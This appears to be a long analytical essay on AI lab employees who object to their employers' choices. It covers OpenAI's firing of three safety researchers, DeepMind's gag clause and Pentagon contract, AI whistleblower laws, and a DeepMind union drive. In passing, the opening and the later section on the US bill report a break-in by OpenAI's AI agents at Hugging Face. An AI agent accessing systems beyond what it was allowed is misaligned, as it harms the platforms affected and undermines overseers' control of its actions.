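In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, accused the company of punishing them for their safety work. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

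OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no details. The podcaster Rob Wiblin thought the reasons the three said they were given were weak, and noted that each had heard a different one in simultaneous meetings. He also cited a later Wall Street Journal report that traced the firings to a leak investigation, which fits OpenAI's account somewhat better.

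Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and most of OpenAI's staff probably can't either, but the dismissals may still affect what staff do. If Ana had worked there and the news had raised her estimate of the risk from 10 to 20 per cent, her expected cost of refusing an assignment would have risen from $100,000 to $200,000, even if the company had fired the three for a good reason. The researchers warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

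An earlier case was just as unclear. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. International Business Times UK's *Google Accused of Retaliation After Reportedly Sacking Employee* describes an engineer at DeepMind in London who had handed out leaflets against military work and brought a tribunal claim over his dismissal. None of these people is known to have lost a job for declining an assignment, so the cases give Ana only a rough idea of what would happen if she declined one.

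### The clause at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's British staff discovered in the autumn of 2026 that some of them had made a similar promise of silence. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC on 21 October that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just resigned, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he had raised the clause with Google in September, in a formal disclosure under whistleblowing law, and that nothing had changed.

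Liguori's interview prompted other staff to read their contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many had signed the clause as a condition of getting the job. OpenAI had presented its terms when employees were leaving and knew what they might want to criticise, whereas new recruits at DeepMind had to give up the right to criticise the company before they had seen it from the inside.

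On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new recruits and removed the part that applied after they left. Existing contracts did not change. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that staff told The Washington Post they wanted the clause removed from those too. An executive's assurance is useful but less secure than a changed contract, because a later executive may decide to enforce the clause.

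The clause may also be partly void. Under section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, an agreement between a worker and an employer is void to the extent that it bars the worker from making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed failures, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A researcher who revealed that a model was dangerous might well meet that test, but one who criticised a legal military contract as immoral might not, so the clause could still apply to that criticism.

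A clause can keep people quiet even if a court would throw it out. Suppose a former employee sees a 5 per cent chance that Google would sue over a critical interview, and expects the defence to cost $200,000. Giving the interview then has an expected cost of $10,000, even if the employee is sure to win. One employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google said that staff could take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels.

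### What the whistleblower laws cover

Lawmakers in California, the European Union and Washington have taken up the problem that the Right to Warn letter described. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, added whistleblower protections to the state's labour code. The EU's AI Act relies on an older and broader law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is still a bill in the US Senate.

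| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and whistleblower directive | US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | In force for AI Act reports since 2 August 2026 | Pending in early November 2026 |
| **Who** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
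| **What they may disclose** | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| **To whom** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues with power to investigate | The employer's internal channel or a public authority, and under some conditions the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, or colleagues with power to act |
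| **Remedy** | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Interim relief and full compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

SB 53 covers the fewest people. California's *Labor Code section 1107* limits its protections to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury caused by losing control of a model. A safety tester probably qualifies, but an engineer who trains models may not, and an economist like Tom Cunningham almost certainly would not. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

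The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high. But an employee can also report a breach of SB 53 without showing any such danger. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a covered employee could report a developer for ignoring its own framework.

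SB 53 (California, 2025) is more favourable to employees once a case reaches court. An employee has to show that retaliation for the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and, in most cases, pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

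The European directive covers far more people, and it protects employees who report a reasonable suspicion that turns out to be wrong. If an employer punishes someone who has reported something, the court presumes that the punishment was retaliation and the employer has to prove otherwise. No contract can waive these rights. The directive also gives some protection to people who go public, for instance if they reported to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if they reasonably believed that the public was in imminent danger.

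The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI report that provider anonymously. The AI Office, which enforces the rules for such models, aims to tell them within 14 working days whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. If Google dismissed DeepMind staff in London for making such a report, they would have to rely mainly on British law, because the EU's whistleblower directive binds member states and Britain is no longer one.

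The American bill comes closest to what the Right to Warn letter asked for, because it covers a substantial and specific danger even where nobody has broken the law. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive exit and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical OpenAI employee who saw the danger of the Hugging Face break-in beforehand and told a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect that employee, whereas the bill's wording seems to fit the case well.

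Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and that the bill was still pending on 5 November. Congress could also weaken the protections that staff in California already have. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House proposal would replace the state's frontier safety law with federal rules.

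Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects employees who take a warning to a newspaper. Kokotajlo wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI in public, but either one would have protected him only for what he told officials or people inside the company.

### Refusing work that is legal

Legal protection lowers the expected cost of speaking up by giving a dismissed employee some chance of compensation. Suppose Ana reports a danger instead of refusing an assignment, again with a 10 per cent chance of dismissal, and would have a 40 per cent chance of recovering her whole $1 million loss in court. Her expected loss if the company dismissed her would be $600,000, so the expected cost of reporting would be $60,000 instead of $100,000. Most of the $1 million is in shares, which the American bill does not mention. Double back pay might not cover them, in which case she would need the court to count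 them as damages or to restore her job and vesting schedule.

If Ana only refuses the assignment, none of the three texts helps her. SB 53 forbids retaliation "for disclosing" information. The European directive defines retaliation as something prompted by a report or a public disclosure, and the American bill protects people who provide information or assist an investigation.

Reporting the project as well as refusing to work on it would only partly protect Ana. The company could not lawfully punish her for the report, but it could argue that it dismissed her for refusing to do her job. Under SB 53 it would need strong evidence for that, and a written refusal might provide it.

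However, an older part of California's labour code forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who refuses to take part in certain activities (California, 2024). A workplace notice at CSUSB, a state university, describes these as activities that would break a state or federal law or regulation, and lists reinstatement among the remedies. SB 53 leaves that protection in place and probably widens its reach, since it imposes new rules on AI companies. An engineer whose manager asked for help with a knowingly false public statement about catastrophic risk could refuse, and would have a good case if the company retaliated.

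But most of the work that troubles lab employees is legal. No law stops a company from training a more powerful model that might speed up a race, or from moving researchers from a safety project to ChatGPT. Unless Ana's contract gives her the right to refuse such work, she does so at her own risk. Some DeepMind staff have since demanded that right.

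## Google's Pentagon contract and the weapons pledge its scientists had signed

The demand at DeepMind grew out of a dispute over Google's military work. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon, the US Defense Department, use its AI models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", as Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) reports. In 2018, several people who later led Google's AI research had publicly promised not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Keeping that promise required little of them at the time, but after April 2026 it might have meant fighting their employer or leaving.

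### What Google and its scientists had promised

Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from DeepMind over the contract, gives the longest account of the dispute in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). He traces the promises about military use back to 2014, when DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google on the condition that its AI would never serve military purposes. An interviewer later told Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran DeepMind until August 2026, that this condition was in a signed contract, and Hassabis did not dispute it. The founders also wanted a semi-independent board for DeepMind, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused, which left no body to hold Google to the condition.

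The weapons pledge came four years later. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) commits its signers to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg also signed, as did three other senior figures at Google: Raia Hadsell, Jay Yagnik and Jeff Dean, who later became its chief scientist. Some of the signers had previously asked the United Nations to regulate these weapons, but according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), this was their first promise about their own conduct.

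Google made a corporate promise the same year, after employees revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project, several resigned, and Google abandoned it. Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Turner writes that these principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

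On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as the reason. Google's right to change its own principles didn't extend to the pledges that Hassabis, Dean and the others had made as individuals.

About 200 DeepMind employees, or 5 per cent of the lab, had already signed a letter in May 2024 asking it to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. By December 2025 Google's Gemini chatbot was available to all US defence personnel for unclassified work.

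### Turner's campaign

Turner's first concern was immigration enforcement rather than weapons. In January 2026, after federal immigration officers had shot people dead in the street, he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies responsible. He decided against organising another petition or a mass resignation, because he thought Google would barely miss a hundred ordinary engineers but might listen to one or two people it couldn't replace. He chose Dean, who had publicly criticised the immigration authorities. Dean suggested writing to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner emailed all three in February, and none replied.

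Later that month the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its AI. Anthropic's contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military contractors, unless it dropped those limits. Anthropic refused. Turner expected the Pentagon to press Google for the same terms, and he refocused his campaign on stopping Google from agreeing.

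He was at a conference in Paris that week and asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to speak out. Russell told the audience that his organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, would probably poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic. Turner says the association neither held the poll nor issued a statement. He says its director gave several reasons, including that the association needed more time and didn't know which principle to cite.

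On 26 February Turner posted a message in an internal DeepMind channel urging Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and he privately asked them to sign a petition. The petition asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that allowed mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human control. Turner counts about 250 signatures, while Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports over 100.

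In March, Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in court. Turner, Dean and 16 others at DeepMind supported Anthropic by signing an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders give a court their opinion. Turner says he recruited eight of the 18. He also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief on Google's behalf, but they didn't. Senior managers kept telling him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would, citing Google's business with the government and its exposure to government competition lawsuits.

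Meanwhile Turner used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. Its two rules would bar the military from using Google's AI to select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, or to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. A neutral auditor would check that the military complied. Inside Google, seven senior employees appointed by the chief scientist would review contracts. Google's leaders could overrule them, but all the company's AI staff would learn of it from a yearly report. To make the plan acceptable to people who would oppose it, Turner gave Google Cloud two of the seven seats, limited any delay to ten days, and left missile defence and logistics unrestricted.

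Turner brought the proposal to a lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review group, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Neither responded at first, but one later referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Turner offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, and heard nothing more before Google signed the contract.

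On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest* (2026) quotes their warning that harmful uses could otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit. Google signed the Pentagon deal the same day, and its staff learned of it from the press rather than from the company.

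Turner resigned in June, according to the Financial Express article *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. He had no job to go to and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. The contract seems to have hastened a departure that was already likely. He had been thinking since February that he might do better safety work elsewhere, and he believes he would have stayed only a few more months if Google had refused the deal.

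Other evidence confirms the public events. The New York Times reported on the petition, the court brief is public, and several news organisations covered the April letter. Turner is the only source for much of what happened in private, including the unanswered emails, the lunch with Dean, Hassabis's instruction and the policy staff's silence. He kept his descriptions of private conversations short and told readers to weigh them with that in mind. Sofia Liguori, the London engineer who later resigned, gave some support to his account of managers' assurances when she told Bloomberg in April that the company had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders. Turner can't know what Dean or Hassabis said to Pichai when he wasn't there.

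### What Google agreed to

The Information first reported the contract's terms, and a Pentagon official later confirmed to Bloomberg that the deal existed. Under one clause, the military "should not" use Google's models for mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" is weaker than "shall not" and imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, although some reports described the clause as a ban. The contract also gives Google no right to control or veto lawful government decisions.

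Even a binding version of the clause would have left the Pentagon wide discretion. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, noted that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person to intervene between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI said it had kept full control of its filters in its own Pentagon deal.

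Turner's proposal also relied on the word "appropriate", but it required human control over each attack and had an auditor check for it, so Google would at least have learned of a dispute over the word.

Google defended the contract as "a responsible approach to supporting national security". In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, it said it was providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms, without custom development. It also repeated its view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner thinks it is misleading to call this "access", because the word suggests that the military's requests would pass through Google, where staff could spot misuse. He guesses that the models will run inside secure military data centres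 with no connection back to the company. If he is right, Google will have no practical way to check whether the Pentagon respects the clause.

Reuters reported that such deals were worth up to $200 million each. That is at most about 0.03% of the roughly $600 billion that big technology companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, so Google probably didn't sign for the fee alone. The government had just tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors for refusing the same terms. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). If Google had refused, it would have sided with Anthropic against the government and most of its own competitors.

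### What the objections achieved

The campaign may have made the Pentagon hesitate, though it didn't stop the contract. In March the New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven after staff protests. A former official told the paper that Google employees' signatures on the Anthropic brief had added to those concerns. Turner, who had introduced Dean to the brief, can reasonably claim some of the credit. The hesitation might also have hurt his cause, since officials who fear that a supplier will back out have a reason to insist on terms that give it no veto, though nobody has reported that they reasoned this way.

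There is better evidence that an internal objection stopped a different project. Google had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Its submission was among the successful ones, but Google withdrew on 11 February. Records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". The credit belongs to the reviewers, because Google withdrew two weeks before Turner began campaigning against a military deal.

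Those reviewers knew what they were being asked to approve. But a contract for any lawful purpose lets the Pentagon use Gemini in new ways without asking Google, so an ethics review may have no chance to reject them. Turner argues that the contract therefore removes the warnings that might have troubled people like Dean and Hassabis.

Google's staff had far more success against Project Maven in 2018, but current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that staff now have less leverage. In 2024 the company fired more than two dozen people who had protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel. Turner expected the number of employees who objected to matter little, so he focused on Dean. He also thought a coalition of several senior people would be fragile, because Google could offer a few of them $15 million each to stay and the rest would lose confidence in one another.

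Turner infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign. The terms are some evidence for this, though less than he suggests. Suppose there was initially a 50 per cent chance that Dean had made the threat, and that Google had a 40 per cent chance of signing these terms if he had and a 95 per cent chance if he hadn't. Google's signing then lowers the probability that he made the threat to (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 30 per cent. Pichai had strong reasons to sign regardless of what Dean said, so we can't confidently infer from the contract whether Dean threatened to resign.

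A commenter on *Why I left Google DeepMind* suggested that Google might have agreed in public while planning to stall, as Bulgaria did with some of Nazi Germany's demands. A company doing this could never admit it. Turner replied that Google had given up any veto and promised to adapt its filters, and that he couldn't think of anyone in its leadership who would want to obstruct the Pentagon.

Some of those who objected left, but even those who were certain the contract was wrong took between about six weeks and six months after the deal to go. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, resigned by early June and said management had lost its moral compass. Andreas Kirsch wrote the day after the deal that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work. He resigned in October.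 Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Liguori also left that month, although she had stopped work the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday.

### Hassabis and the seat at the table

Hassabis has defended Google's military work in general terms. When an interviewer asked whether he had compromised on the 2014 condition, he said he hadn't. He argued that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that Google needed to work with governments. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

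That last claim is hard to reconcile with the removal of two explicit prohibitions. Hassabis could reply that the prohibitions were only conclusions drawn from the test, which now gives a different answer. But employees who joined Google because it had ruled out weapons were relying on that conclusion rather than on the test. Turner objects that people should commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. He adds that Google can't weigh the benefits and harms of classified uses it knows nothing about.

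Hassabis told his biographer that he had once wanted safety guarantees that didn't depend on trusting anyone at Google. After the negotiations failed, he came to think that such guarantees wouldn't have worked anyway, because a governance board would probably make the wrong decision in a crisis and principles written years ahead would probably draw the line in the wrong place. He decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead, so that he could help decide safety questions as they came up.

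In a shorter article for Transformer, Turner responded by asking what the seat at the table had achieved. Hassabis had that seat for the Pentagon contract, and Google still accepted terms that Turner considers close to the worst he could have imagined. In the longer essay, he argues that an individual in that position faces the same pressure as a board, but without any transparency, and that their shares, friendships and self-image all depend on the company.

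The public record is probably unfair to Hassabis. Companies announce the contracts they sign but seldom the ones they turn down, and the public knows about the drone contest only because Bloomberg saw the records. If Hassabis had talked Pichai out of five worse deals, Turner might never have heard of them. But the same secrecy makes the argument for a seat at the table almost impossible to disprove, because its defenders can respond to any failure by saying that things would have been worse without them.

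Someone in Hassabis's position could test the argument privately. In February 2026 he could have written down the least he expected his influence to achieve, such as one binding limit in any classified contract. When Google signed a contract without such a limit, he would have had to conclude that he had less influence than he thought, or explain to himself why the standard had been wrong. Influence also depends on what colleagues think a person will do if they ignore him. A scientist who will stay whatever happens can still persuade Pichai, but Pichai doesn't risk losing him by disagreeing.

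### Whether staying broke the pledge

Turner thinks the pledge's signers should have left Google or explained themselves. Google was trying to build the world's best AI and supply it to a military that wanted autonomous weapons, and the company had signed away its power to restrict how the military used it. He thinks those who stayed and kept improving the models were supporting the development of such weapons, and were responsible for doing so even if secrecy kept them from knowing the details.

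The signers have a serious defence in the wording of the pledge, which covers weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Nobody has shown that Gemini is part of such a weapon, and IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that Google's models independently select targets. The signers may dislike an officer using Gemini to summarise intelligence reports, or even to suggest targets for a person to approve, but the pledge doesn't clearly cover either use. The public evidence doesn't support the claim that Dean or Hassabis participated in making or using a lethal autonomous weapon.

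"Support" is broader than "participate in". If it includes any contribution, however indirect, a signer could not work for a company that sells chips or electricity to the Pentagon. The signers can hardly have meant that, since Google had only just decided to give up Project Maven when they signed, and the pledge didn't ask anyone to leave a company that did military work. But if "support" covers only work on the weapons themselves, it adds almost nothing to "participate in", and the pledge's drafters presumably included both terms for a reason.

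A sensible reading lies between these and considers how much a person contributes and how foreseeable the result is. Liguori joined DeepMind to work on routing power through electrical grids, which would be a remote form of support for a weapon. The case is stronger against Dean, who helped to lead the Gemini project, and Hassabis, who ran the lab that built it. It is stronger still against DeepMind itself, because it signed the pledge as an organisation and supplying Gemini is a large part of what it does. But whether DeepMind broke its promise depends partly on how the Pentagon uses the model, which is secret.

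Turner offers signers three honest options: explain publicly why staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it and why, or quit. This is a reasonable demand even if staying didn't breach the pledge, since a signer with a good defence can give it. Hassabis, Dean and Russell do not appear to have replied publicly to his essay. Google told the BBC in October that it follows a consistent process for reviewing government contracts, but did not address the pledge.

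Dean announced in August that he was leaving after 27 years. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured the pledge by leaving, though he acknowledged that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon deal. The known facts suggest other motives. Dean was founding a company called Discovery Loop to automate machine learning research, and Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep him and his co-founders, who wanted the freedom of a start-up. Financial Express' *DeepMind leads Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat powered Google* reports that they left on friendly terms, with Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a founding investor and research partner. Dean's departure would show that the pledge held only if the pledge had influenced his decision, and there is no sign that it did.

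Hassabis stopped running DeepMind the same day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026). He said he wanted time to focus on the big picture. None of the Google signers Turner names is known to have resigned over the contract.

### Why the pledge was easy to live with

The 2018 pledge was probably meant for systems that engineers build as weapons. An engineer assigned to a targeting system would know that it applied. It doesn't seem to have been written for a general-purpose model that one customer uses to write emails and another might connect to a drone, and its verbs give little guidance on how responsible the builder of such a model is.

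The pledge also didn't specify an event that would require a signer to act. Google removed its prohibitions in February 2025, put Gemini on a military platform that December, supplied AI agents for unclassified work in March 2026 and signed the classified deal in April. At each step a signer could decide that nothing decisive had happened, much as the researcher in the earlier example accepted five projects, each slightly worse than the last. The decisive event would be a weapon using Gemini to kill someone without human intervention, and that would probably be classified.

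A person can avoid this problem by setting a red line, which means deciding in advance what event would make them refuse, speak out or leave. For example, a signer could have promised to resign within 90 days if Google let any military use a model they worked on and the contract had no binding ban on autonomous weapons. The signer would need to know only what the contract allowed, not what the Pentagon was doing. Within a day of the deal, press reports would have given Dean and Hassabis good reason to think that Google had crossed that line, and as senior executives they could have asked to see the contract's wording.

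The signers would still have needed someone to hold them to the pledge. The Future of Life Institute collected 5,218 signatures, but the pledge gave it no role in asking signers how they were keeping their promise, and set no penalty for breaking it. Turner questioned signers himself, as a junior colleague with no authority over them. A signer who wanted to be held to the promise could have named a person outside Google to ask for a public answer on a fixed date. Leo Gao's pledge against capabilities work is worded quite differently, but its signers will also need someone to check how they are keeping it.

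Hassabis's objection to principles written years in advance does apply to red lines. A precise promise made in 2018 might have ruled out contracts to analyse drone footage but failed to cover general-purpose models. Signers could address this by reviewing their promise every year and publishing any change with a reason. Hassabis could then have withdrawn his pledge in February 2025, when he helped remove Google's own ban on weapons. DeepMind's staff would have known more than a year before the Pentagon deal that they could no longer rely on his pledge.

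## The DeepMind union's demand for a right to refuse work

In the spring of 2026, staff at DeepMind's London office began seeking an agreement between Google and a trade union that would let any employee refuse a project on moral grounds. This would be harder to withdraw than the weapons pledge, which a signer could give up at any time, or Google's AI principles, which the company had already rewritten.

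### From the members' vote to the ballot

The Communication Workers Union (CWU) polled its DeepMind members in April 2026. Reports that Google was close to a deal with the Pentagon prompted the vote, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. Ninety-eight per cent backed asking Google to recognise the union as the staff's negotiator, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. No frontier lab had ever recognised a union. In early May the CWU and a second union, Unite, formally asked Google for recognition on behalf of at least 1,000 people and gave it ten working days to respond.

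Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". Google had a point, because only union members voted, and people who join a union usually want their employer to recognise it. The 98 per cent result therefore doesn't show what the rest of the office thought.

On 20 May Google refused the request but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The two sides then had 20 working days to talk, which they could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. They did so in November.

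Staff had still not voted by 1 December, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number of people the union would represent at 1,200. The union will win if more people vote yes than no. Its organisers hope that more than half the staff will vote. If exactly half did, 301 yes votes would be enough, about a quarter of the staff. With that little support, the union could make Google negotiate but would have trouble running a strike.

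Two union supporters told Steinhorn that DeepMind's managers had first argued that unions were undemocratic and then become more cautious after bad publicity in October. Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### What Google would have to negotiate

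Most of the union's demands concern what Google does as a company. According to Computer Weekly, the staff want it to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, restore its old promise not to make weapons or surveillance tools, and set up an independent ethics body. Gizmodo's *DeepMind workers vote to unionize following Google’s Pentagon AI deal* also lists stronger whistleblower protection among the demands. A DeepMind employee writing in ZNetwork's *AI workers against the war machine* also wanted assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

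A right to refuse would be a smaller concession for Google than a ban on military contracts, since the company could keep every contract it has. It may also appeal to more of the staff. According to HR NEWS, Sofia Liguori, the London engineer who resigned in October, has said that many colleagues accept military work because they think the West must defend itself against Russia and China. Those colleagues would probably vote against a ban, but they would lose little if others could refuse the work.

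Google has not agreed to any of this. According to Steinhorn's sources, its legal argument is that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy and corporate governance fall outside the negotiations. Google says its policies prohibit retaliation, though some staff told the BBC they feared for their careers if they spoke publicly about military work (Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*).

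Google is largely right about what the law can force it to discuss. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, a union that wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee can insist on negotiating over pay, hours and holidays, but it can't insist on reaching an agreement. The two sides may agree to cover more, and the Act's general definition of collective bargaining includes the terms of employment and the allocation of work. Google could therefore lawfully agree to let engineers refuse assignments, but it could also decline to discuss it.

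The union could then consider a strike. An employer can't normally sue a British union for calling a strike if the members have approved it in a proper ballot and the dispute is wholly or mainly about matters such as terms of employment. A strike for a contractual right to refuse military work might meet the second condition, but a strike to end the Pentagon contract probably wouldn't.

The closest precedent is *BBC v Hearn*. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final by satellite because viewers in apartheid South Africa would be able to watch. The Court of Appeal ruled against the union. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that there might have been a proper trade dispute if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. In a 1982 shipping case, another senior judge, Lord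 Cross, warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by demanding that the employer add terms about it to employment contracts. DeepMind's staff would have to show that they wanted the clause for themselves and weren't using it to attack the Pentagon deal.

Computer Weekly reports that DeepMind staff around the world were also considering "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini significantly but continue their other work. This would put pressure on Google, but in Britain it would need the same kind of ballot and dispute as a full strike to be safe from a lawsuit.

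### Sofia Liguori's year of organising

Liguori spent more than a year trying to change Google from the inside. When she joined DeepMind in May 2023, she knew nothing about Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel that Google shares with Amazon. She learned of it when Google dismissed the American protesters in 2024. According to HR NEWS, London had no similar movement and she "really didn't know what to do," so she bought a hoodie supporting Palestine and wore it to the office.

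She then had a baby, followed the war in Gaza from home, and thought about not going back. A colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons put her in touch with the people organising a union, and she decided to return. In *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) she describes writing to her immediate colleagues soon after returning in August 2025 to urge them to act. Her team looked for beneficial uses of AI, and she told them that trying to stop a genocide would surely count as one. Israel strongly rejects the charge of genocide. Google has said its contract isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

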